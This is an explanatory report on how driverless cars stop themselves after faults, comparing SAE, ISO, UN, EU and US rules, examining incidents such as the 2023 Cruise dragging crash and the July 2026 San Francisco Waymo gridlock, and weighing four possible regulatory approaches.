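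To stop in its lane, the car has to steer, so it needs data on where the lane goes. Another camera or a laser sensor may still detect the markings. Otherwise, the car can follow the last stretch of lane it detected, using wheel-speed and rotation sensors to track its own movement. This works only briefly, because a one-degree error in direction puts the car 1.8 metres off course after 106 metres.

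Stopping on the shoulder also requires the car to detect what is beside and behind it. If the car has slowed to 45 mph and traffic in the next lane is travelling at 70 mph, a vehicle behind gains 56 metres during a five-second lane change, so the rear sensors must have a range well beyond that. The car must also check that the shoulder is wide enough and clear of people and stopped vehicles.

Stopping in a chosen refuge, such as an emergency bay or a side street, is usually safer than stopping on the shoulder. To get there, the car needs a working motor and its position on a map. Continuing slowly to an exit requires nearly all the capabilities of ordinary driving, including handling a junction at the end. A car doing 30 mph among others doing 65 is also a hazard.

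The table assumes that the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared and that each sideways move takes five seconds. Getting from the middle lane of three to the shoulder takes two moves.

| Kind of stop | What the car must still sense | What must still work | Time from 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line braking | Nothing outside the car | Brakes | 7 seconds |
| In the lane | The lane ahead, or a recent record of it | Brakes, steering | 7 seconds |
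| On the shoulder | Lane, shoulder, traffic beside and behind | Brakes, steering | 17 seconds |
| Refuge a mile away | The same, plus position on a map | Brakes, steering, motor | 2 minutes at 30 mph |
| Exit five miles away | Nearly everything | Brakes, steering, motor | 10 minutes at 30 mph |

The backup power supply has to last as long as the manoeuvre. If the computer, sensors, steering and brakes together draw 2 kilowatts, a seven-second manoeuvre uses 4 watt-hours, while a ten-minute one uses 333, nearly half of what an ordinary 12-volt car battery holds.

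A longer manoeuvre also gives the remaining equipment more time to fail. If that equipment fails once every 1,000 hours, the chance of a second failure is about 1 in 500,000 during a seven-second stop and 1 in 6,000 during a slow ten-minute drive to the exit. Even the larger chance is far below the 4% chance of a collision in the earlier example, so a car whose remaining systems are working properly should usually keep going until it reaches a better place. This reasoning does not apply if the fault is getting worse, as with a brake leak, or if the car can no longer sense its surroundings well enough to avoid hitting people on the way.

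### From detecting the fault to leaving the scene

A car begins a safe stop only if it detects that something is wrong, so even the most elaborate stopping system gives no protection against a silent failure, which the car doesn't detect. To find faults, the car's computers check one another's signals, compare camera and radar data, and monitor for drops in voltage or brake pressure. A blocked lens is fairly easy to detect because the image loses contrast.

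The car next has to work out what it can still do. If the front camera has failed but the radar and side cameras still work, it might reach the shoulder at reduced speed. If the steering has failed, it can only brake in a straight line. The main computer may itself fail, so a designer can have it regularly send an updated stopping path to a second computer, which follows the last path it received if the main one stops sending them.

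The United Nations drafters left this design work to manufacturers. *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a June 2026 amendment under which manufacturers are asked to describe how the system responds to failures. The description can cover fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems or the removal of automated driving functions. Redundancy means having a second computer or brake controller. Diversity means the second one works differently, so the same software fault is less likely to disable both.

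A stopping place outside the lane can still be unsafe. A shoulder just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill gives approaching drivers little time to see the car, and an empty stretch of kerb may be a fire station's exit. In the Atlanta storm, a Waymo trying to pull over safely chose a flooded car park and got stuck. A car that cannot recognise water, smoke or a railway crossing may stop somewhere more dangerous than the traffic it left.

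In an ordinary car, the driver's hands and feet are the backup if powered steering or braking fails. A driverless car needs backups that work without them. These typically include two brake controllers, a steering motor with two sets of windings, and two power supplies, kept separate so that a short circuit in one cannot drain the other. A steering motor running on half its windings produces less force, and turning the wheels takes the most force at very low speed, so the car may be able to change lanes but not turn into a tight parking bay.

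Other drivers need warning before the car slows. Hazard lights can warn them, but on most cars they use the same lamps as the indicators, so the car can't easily signal a fault and a lane change at the same time. After the stop, a robotaxi has nobody aboard who can set out a warning triangle.

After stopping, the car must call for help. A UK paper of October 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), sorts remote support into four categories: disabling the automation, observing the fleet, giving the car information, and driving it remotely. The paper suggests that new requirements may be needed for cars that do not get the expected remote support, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

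Moving the car again can be harder than stopping it. The original fault may have cleared, as when rain washes a lens clean, but a person or system has to confirm that. Police and firefighters may also need the car out of the way before its owner is ready to move it. Another British paper, from April 2026, covers instructions from such officials, including orders to pull over or move out of the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It would let manufacturers comply through remote intervention or by allowing the official to drive, though an official can't drive a car that has no steering wheel.

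### What the standards and UN rules say

The 2021 edition of SAE's J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The 2018 edition did not require the vehicle to be stopped. Neither edition sets a minimum level of safety for the stopping place. Under J3016's notes, the vehicle may stop in its current path, make a longer manoeuvre out of active traffic, or return to the depot.

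J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a controlled stop in path that the vehicle makes when the driving system has stopped working or, in a Level 3 car, when the person has ignored the request to take over. J3016 does not count this as the driving system achieving a minimal risk condition. Two cars could therefore be stopped in the same lane and equally exposed, with only one counted as having reached a minimal risk condition.

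The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) focuses on the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop. The first part of its standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1 (2024), covers the general framework and two kinds of stop, straight and in-lane. A manufacturer can follow that part even if its cars cannot reach the shoulder.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers conditionally automated lane keeping, calls a safe stop a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and requires the vehicle to be "slowed down inside the lane". If the lane markings are not visible, the car must keep to an appropriate path given the traffic and the road. Hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts. After the car has stopped, the system switches off and the car must not move away without manual input. Since January 2023 the regulation has also covered systems that change lanes, but it does not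 require them to leave the lane before stopping.

The newest rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Both replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". They distinguish between features that need a fallback user, who must resume control on request, and features that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that if the fallback user is unavailable or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

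The rules are much less definite about where the car should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of proposed guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how the car gets there or what the end state must be. The drafters expect the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Their examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. Under this guidance, a stop in the lane can therefore satisfy the rules.

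In April 2026, SAE proposed a stricter reading for features that leave their operational design domain. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both kinds of feature must then aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules. Because the requirement is only to aim for this, a car that tries and fails could still comply. The proposal applies only to departures from the domain, so it does not cover every fault.

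The drafters had not settled how far the two kinds of feature should differ. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a paper at the end of April recommended leaving out an explanation of this point because the group had not fully explored it. In September the UK still listed open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess risk and what a car must do after it has stopped. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group then proposed requiring a car to fall back to a mitigated risk condition whenever there is too little time to hand over to the user, or the time runs out before the user is suitably engaged.

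European Union law comes closest to regulating where a vehicle stops. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible location, taking account of the surrounding traffic and the road. A stop in the middle lane is hard to reconcile with this requirement if the vehicle can reach a clear shoulder, but is allowed when nothing better is possible. The vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

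| Document | Main subject | Must the car leave the traffic lane? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 (2021) | Definitions | No |
| ISO 23793-1 (2024) | Straight and in-lane stops | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Lane keeping with a fallback user | No, the basic stop is in the lane |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | All automated driving systems | No, according to the proposed guidance |
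| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Only if a safer place is within reach |

Whether any rule could demand a pullover every time is a separate question, and it depends on what a damaged car can still do.

### From "minimum" to "mitigated"

The UN drafters have changed the adjective twice. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), the expert group on automated vehicles explained in February 2020 that it used "minimal" rather than "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solutions. "Minimum" suggests the lowest possible risk, which no car can be certain of achieving from a blocked motorway lane. Regulation 157 nevertheless kept "minimum".

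The drafting papers of April and May 2026 replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex table. The summaries give no reason for the change. The new term implies less about how safe the stop is, because a car can mitigate a risk without reducing it to near the minimum.

British terminology had already moved in this direction. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in a British Standards Institution vocabulary, records two definitions from that year. In January the condition was a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it was a stable, stopped condition that the driver or the system reaches "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". The later wording is more realistic but easier to meet, because almost any stop is less risky than continuing to drive blind.

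### Which rules are in force

Adoption in June did not make either UN document binding on manufacturers. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. Under the United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, governments have six months to object. The regulation will enter into force unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot apply before the end of January 2027.

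The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party is expected to start a process to incorporate some or all of it, and that a party that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. The United States helped draft the regulation, but that does not oblige American robotaxi companies to follow it.

US federal safety standards have no general rule on how or where an automated vehicle must stop itself. They require a car to be able to stop after part of its hydraulic brake system fails, but that rule was written for a driver pressing a pedal. NHTSA's voluntary guidance of 2017 encourages companies to document how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition, preferably outside an active lane. The agency began updating its guidance on 31 July 2026 and is taking comments for a year. Possible chapters in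 the update include remote assistance, dealings with emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. No chapter title mentions fallback or stopping, though a chapter on system capabilities could cover both.

California's rules go further, but they also include little about where a car should stop. A state law in force since 2013 requires the car to be able to come to a complete stop if the technology fails and the operator does not or cannot take control. The driverless rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles introduced in April 2018 defined the minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition", without specifying a place. They also required companies to give the police a plan that covers how to remove a vehicle from the road.

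Since 1 July 2026, another California law has allowed emergency officials to send a company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This would help firefighters at a substation, provided that the company's systems are working and the cars can still move, which a car stopped by a fault may be unable to do.

China had no mandatory national standard for automated driving systems when the UN rules were adopted. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported on 26 June that the industry ministry was speeding up work on one for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standard will build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements, which could include a duty to leave the lane. The global regulation has no such duty, and the ministry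 did not mention one.

### A bad stop can still count as a success

Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to report certain events after their cars are on the road, including the driving system's failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when it was necessary. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises SAE's comment of 26 April 2026 on this item. SAE pointed out that the text does not require a report when the car achieves the condition in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define, or when conflicts with other road users occur during the manoeuvre. SAE's revision kept the four existing descriptions of a reportable failure, so it did not close this gap.

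Suppose a fleet's cars stop themselves 1,000 times in a month. In 998 cases they come to a standstill as intended, 150 of them in a lane of moving traffic, and in the other two the system fails to complete the stop. The manufacturer reports only the two failures under this heading. If one of the 150 stops in traffic led to a crash, other reporting duties could apply, but the other 149 would stay in the company's own records. A regulator could not tell this fleet from one whose 998 successful stops were all in lay-bys.

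When a robotaxi stalls at an intersection while waiting for an answer from remote staff, its operator can argue that the trip was due to continue and that no mitigated risk condition was necessary. By that argument, even the stall that held up an ambulance in San Francisco would not count as a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the reporting duty narrow. If companies had to report every stop in a lane, they would send in thousands of harmless ones, and a designer might be tempted to make a damaged car keep driving towards the shoulder to reduce the count. A short record of each stop would avoid much of this. It could give the place, the reason, how long the stop lasted and whether anyone had to swerve, and companies could submit totals instead of a report on each event. The UK's September paper listed reporting and data recording after a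 stop for the next phase of the UN work, whose first session was due in The Hague in December.

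## Whether a safe pullover can be required in all circumstances

In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to make robotaxi companies prevent disabled vehicles from blocking travel lanes, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. This requirement would go further than any of the rules described so far.

The strongest form of the demand is that an automated car that cannot or should not continue must always stop outside moving traffic, in a place where it endangers nobody. The argument for this demand is that the company chose to put a car on the road with nobody aboard who could push it aside, so the company should bear the consequences of a fault, not a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the car.

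A car can pull over safely only if it detects that it has failed, can still steer and brake, can reach a place to pull over, would be safer stopping there than continuing, and would not endanger others by stopping. If each condition held in 99.8% of forced stops, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 99%.

### Failures that the car does not detect

In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 when it came to a construction zone. According to Slade, whose account appears in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026), the car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, and a highway patrol car began to chase it. If the software did not detect a problem, a duty to pull over would have made no difference.

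A separate monitoring system could catch some silent failures, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose a fleet's software fails silently once per million miles, and a monitor detects 90% of these failures but also stops a car that is working properly once every 50,000 miles. Over 208 million miles, the monitor would catch 187 of 208 failures and cause 4,160 unnecessary stops, or about 22 for every failure caught. A more sensitive monitor might catch some of the other 21, but it would cause more unnecessary stops, each with its own risk.

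Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined what could happen after five causes of a forced stop, including a power failure and a lost data connection. The car could stop itself in most cases, but in some it would have kept driving and broken traffic rules or exceeded its design limits. This raised the question of whether someone outside the car has to monitor it continuously.

### No power to steer or brake

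Suppose each of a driverless car's two power supplies fails once per 10,000 hours. At an average of 20 mph, the fleet's 208 million miles a year take 10.4 million hours, so it would have about 2,080 such failures a year. Getting to the shoulder takes 17 seconds, and the chance that the other supply fails independently in that time is about 1 in 2 million. Across the fleet, a car would lose both supplies in this way about once in 1,000 years.

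A fire, a crash or water in the electronics can disable both power supplies at once. If one power failure in 1,000 has such a shared cause, about two cars a year in the fleet will lose all power. A third supply of the same design would help little. Kröger and Brettin write that experience in the nuclear industry has shown that extra copies of a safety system cannot achieve extremely low failure rates unless the copies differ in design.

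Heavy lorries have emergency brakes that work without electricity. Air pressure holds back strong springs, and if the air escapes, the springs apply the brakes. A similar device on a robotaxi could guarantee that it stops, but not that it stops somewhere safe, because nothing would be steering.

### No refuge within reach

The Golden Gate Bridge is 1.7 miles long and has no shoulder. A car that can still drive at 30 mph will be off it within three and a half minutes. If the motor fails at the 45 mph limit, however, the car might roll for half a mile, so it will stop on the bridge unless it is already near the far end.

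Tunnels raise the same problem. European Union law requires some long new tunnels without an emergency lane to have lay-bys no more than 1,000 metres apart. A car that can only brake in a straight line will almost certainly stop outside them.

Britain has faced this problem with human drivers. It built stretches of motorway without a hard shoulder and at first spaced the emergency bays up to about a mile and a half apart. After public alarm over deaths in stopped cars, the government added bays and equipment to detect stationary vehicles, and in 2023 it cancelled plans for more of these roads. No rule could have made every broken-down car reach a bay, so the authorities had to change the roads, which a robotaxi company cannot do.

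### When going on is safer than stopping

Suppose a car doing 30 mph detects a fault 15 metres before a railway line. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 22 metres and stops on the tracks. Braking twice as hard would stop it in 11 metres, short of the line. Driving on would take it clear of the crossing in a little over two seconds. Either is better than the gentle stop that suits most roads, but the car's map or cameras must identify the crossing.

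In March 1999 a lorry driver in the Mont Blanc tunnel noticed smoke coming from his vehicle and stopped near the middle of the tunnel. The fire killed 39 people. Drivers in tunnels are now generally told to drive a burning vehicle out if they can, although the natural response to smoke is to stop. Rising water can also make a stop dangerous, as when the Waymo in Atlanta selected a flooded car park to stop in.

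Other people can also be the danger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes how vandals attacked a Waymo and left its passenger helpless. A human driver might have edged away from the attackers.

Pulling over can be of little help, as a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, showed in August 2025. A Waymo got stuck there among stopped cars, and remote assistance staff could not get it moving and called 911, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news, adds that the California Highway Patrol was sending traffic back the way it had come, but the robotaxi could not go back. An officer spent about half an hour moving it to a park-and-ride lot.

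If the fire had reached the road, the shoulder would have been about as dangerous as the lane. The car needed to follow an officer's instruction to turn back. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to move Waymos out of traffic during emergencies.

### Stops that endanger others

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to the scene of a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026 until a police officer got in and drove the car away. Local ambulance officials said, according to Machine Herald, that the delay did not affect any patient and that responders reached the scene within about 57 seconds. An ambulance with no other way through might have lost much more time.

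Leaving the lane does not always solve the problem. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 incidents, most involving robotaxis. In one, several cars in Austin pulled over as designed during severe weather in 2024 but still partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In another, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time on narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023.

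Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping can lower the risk to the car while obstructing everyone else. They want cars to recognise police gestures, follow spoken instructions and accept more guidance from remote staff. That could have helped on Interstate 280, but it would not help a car with no power. Their list of incidents includes a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine and a car that police pulled over for driving without headlights. The list has no mileage or count of uneventful stops, so it cannot show how often stopping goes wrong.

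Even an empty shoulder may be needed for something else. Florida opens some motorway shoulders to traffic during hurricane evacuations, so a car that pulled over there would block a lane then. Kröger and Brettin note that a fleet could also run out of acceptable shoulder space if many of its cars stopped at the same time.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A pullover can itself injure someone. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The driver fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at about 19 mph and came to a stop with her underneath. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

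Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Their reports came out in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had therefore tried to clear the lane. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

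The car could steer and brake, and the side of the road was close, but its system had not located the woman. If the car had stayed in the lane, it would have blocked traffic but would not have dragged her.

A supporter of the absolute duty could reply that it requires a *safe* pullover, and this one was not safe. But then the car must be allowed to stay where it is whenever moving would be more dangerous, so the duty is no longer absolute. A strict rule against blocking lanes would also encourage designers to make the car move in doubtful cases. Cruise already had a reason to do this, because San Francisco's transport agency had been complaining about robotaxis that stopped in travel lanes.

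Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. In its recall report to NHTSA, it attributed the problem to the subsystem that detects collisions, and the remedy was new software that would keep the car stationary after a similar crash. Cruise estimated that without the fix, a crash of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 208 million miles a year would have between two and 21 of them each year. Cruise's driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, so years of driving could easily have passed without exposing the fault.

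California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video but had not told them about the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had meant to deceive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

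### The Fourth of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and traffic jammed in and around the Presidio, a San Francisco park with few roads in or out. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that around a dozen Waymos got stuck, while ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens. The higher count is more likely, because KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports more than 30 in one parking area alone.

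SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) reports that some Waymos ran out of battery and needed a tow, which Waymo confirmed without giving a number. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and CBS News reports that some removals took three to four hours. Elsewhere, other Waymos lined up behind a disabled one instead of driving round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them gradually realised that the robotaxis were not moving and overtook them one by one.

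In a jam like this, a car may have no gap through which to reach the kerb, however good its sensors are, and once its battery is flat it cannot pull over at all. But a battery drains gradually. If a stationary robotaxi draws 4 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, the last 20 kilowatt-hours will power it for five hours. The operator therefore has time to send the car away before the roads fill up, or to keep it out of the area if its charge is low.

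Many people also lost phone service in the crowd. Phil Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that cars cannot get help if they cannot communicate, and that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and its cars were not the only cause of that congestion. Uber, a competitor that blamed Waymo for blocking key roads, said that two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less by 9 pm. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

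### How many stops would end outside a refuge

Suppose a fleet's cars have to stop themselves once every 50,000 miles. Over 208 million miles a year, that makes 4,160 forced stops. If 99% reach a refuge, about 42 do not. The table shows results for other stop rates and other shares reaching a refuge.

| Miles per forced stop | Share that reach a refuge | Forced stops a year | Stops outside a refuge |
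|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95% | 4,160 | 208 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 4,160 | 42 |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 4,160 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 99.99% | 4,160 | 0.4 |
| 500,000 | 95% | 416 | 21 |

Even with a 99.99% success rate, the fleet has a 34% chance each year of breaking an absolute duty at least once. The success rate can also mislead. The fleet in the last row reaches a refuge less reliably than the fleet at 99%, but it leaves half as many cars outside a refuge because it has far fewer forced stops.

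Stops may also cluster, as in San Francisco's power cut, when people had to retrieve Waymos at least 63 times, according to the SFCTA.

At the invented collision risks used earlier (4% for a stop in a busy lane, 0.04% on the shoulder), 4,160 stops a year in a busy lane would lead to about 166 collisions. If 99% of the cars reached the shoulder, there would be about 3.3 collisions a year, half of them involving cars on the shoulder. Raising the share to 99.9% would prevent another 1.5. Halving the number of faults instead would prevent slightly more, so once nearly all cars reach the shoulder, making faults rarer may be better than improving the pullover further.

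Cars driven by people also break down. The motoring association AAA answers roughly 30 million calls for roadside help a year, or about one for every 110,000 miles that Americans drive. This figure is only a rough guide to how often cars get stranded, because AAA serves only its members and many calls are for cars at home with a flat battery. Still, it suggests that an assumption of one forced stop per 50,000 miles is not absurd.

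California's vehicle code restricts stopping on the road where there is room to pull off, but exempts a vehicle so disabled that the driver cannot avoid stopping there. That driver can often wave traffic past or ask bystanders to push, but an empty robotaxi has to wait for someone to arrive. Its operator should therefore have to show that help comes quickly.

### Remote help and the way out of a stop

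Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons a car might be forced to stop, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the car, and argue that existing rules don't specify enough about what should happen next. A remote operator must decide whether the car should stay, rejoin traffic or drive slowly to a better place.

If a car has stopped in a motorway lane, there is a strong case for trying to reach the shoulder. But the connection may drop on the way, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to it being stationary may not expect it to move. Sometimes neither staying nor moving is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin based their scenarios on two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and considered only private cars. Their work is useful for identifying the choices, but cannot show how often each one arises.

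Remote staff are also a less certain backup than they seem, because advice is no use to a car that can no longer drive.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider a car that requests a remote operator's help at a construction site because its own software cannot handle the site. If the connection fails halfway through, the car has to rely on software that was not designed for these conditions. Simply braking is a poor solution, since several of the same researchers had found in simulations of an urban road that straight-line braking could be unsafe because of the vehicle behind.

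One proposal would allow remote operation only where the car can reach an adequate stop without a connection, using a dedicated stopping system. Remote staff could then no longer take a car anywhere its software cannot go, though the proposal allows for possible exceptions when someone is in imminent danger. It is an untested concept, and the stopping system would still have to cope with construction sites.

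### Four possible rules

A regulator could require a safe pullover in all circumstances, restrict where the cars drive, set a target for how often they stop outside a refuge, or require companies to avoid unreasonable risk.

| Rule | What the company must do | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute duty | Reach a safe refuge at every forced stop | Count the stops outside one |
| Route restriction | Drive only where an acceptable stop is possible | Compare routes with a map of refuges and with live closures |
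| Target probability | Keep stops outside a refuge below a set rate | Audit a log of every forced stop |
| Duty to avoid unreasonable risk | Take every reasonable precaution | Review the safety case, then investigate serious stops |

The best argument for an absolute duty is that it is clear. It would allow no excuses and would give companies a strong reason to install backup brakes, steering and power. But no large fleet could comply for long, so regulators would have to ban driverless cars or ignore violations. A designer who feared a penalty might also repeat Cruise's mistake and make a car pull over when it should stay where it is.

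Charging the company a fixed amount each time a vehicle blocks a lane, whoever was at fault, would keep much of the incentive to pull over safely without requiring it when it is impossible. At $10,000 a stop, 42 stops would cost the fleet $420,000 a year, or 0.2 cents a mile. That is probably too little to change much, so the charge might have to rise with the length of the delay. The company would also have to pay far more for injuries during a pullover than for a blocked lane.

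A route restriction deals with the danger before a fault occurs. Kröger and Brettin suggest that if a forced stop in some area would leave a car in an unacceptable position, the car perhaps should not drive there, even if it is fully able to. This makes sense for a road with a level crossing where traffic often queues across the tracks.

Requiring a safe pullover everywhere would ban automated vehicles from bridges and tunnels without shoulders, which could do more harm than good. Suppose trips that cross such a stretch make up a tenth of the fleet's miles, and all 42 stops outside a refuge happen there. If 4% of those stops led to a collision, which is an invented rate, ending the trips would prevent about 1.7 collisions a year. But it would also shift up to 20.8 million miles to human drivers, who would have about 64 more injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's figures. A collision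 on a bridge may be worse than the average injury crash, and the estimate leaves out delayed ambulances, but the gap is large.

Temporary restrictions are much less burdensome. An operator could keep its cars out of the Presidio for one evening, or off a bridge in high wind. Mandelman wants state regulators to consider banning Waymos from city streets altogether during major events, which goes further than the evidence requires. But the plans for 4 July already included a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage traffic, and it did not prevent the trouble, so a regulator needs to check both the plan and where the cars went.

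A target probability allows for some failed stops but limits their share. It is also easier to verify than a crash rate, because forced stops are much more common than serious crashes. By the rule of three, if 300 forced stops in a row all reach a refuge, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 99%. The illustrative fleet would have that many forced stops in 26 days. A fleet with Tesla's 3.11 million driverless miles would have had only about 62, so even a perfect record would only show a success rate of at least 95%.

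The target should limit bad stops per mile rather than the share of stops that go wrong. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by adding easy, unnecessary stops in car parks. An annual average also hides clusters, so the regulator would need a separate limit on how many cars may be stuck in one place at once. The number itself is the hardest part to justify, because a target of 42 bad stops means accepting in advance that one of those cars may block an ambulance.

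A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk covers cases that nobody listed. It would allow a car to stop in its lane after hitting a pedestrian, cross railway tracks despite a fault or leave a burning tunnel. But the duty is vague, so a company may not learn until after a death that its precautions fell short, and a small regulator may struggle to challenge the company's engineers. Brettin and colleagues expect a court to consider whether a less risky alternative was available. A company would then find it hard to defend leaving out a backup that its competitors had installed, but easier to defend a car that lost both power supplies in a fire.

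Regulators could also make the narrower demand that robotaxis not block first responders. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports that on 28 July 2026 Congressman Kevin Mullin, with Lurie beside him, proposed federal standards meant to prevent this, which is the most serious harm from a stalled car. Even when the car has no safe place to pull over, a company could meet much of this demand by answering its emergency hotline promptly and giving the police a quick way to move the car.

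The target and the general duty complement each other because each catches failures that the other misses. A regulator who looked at stops one by one might excuse all 42, while the annual count would show that the fleet has too many. But the count would not have revealed what was wrong at Cruise, because a log of forced stops would have recorded a success if the car had reached the kerb with the woman still underneath.
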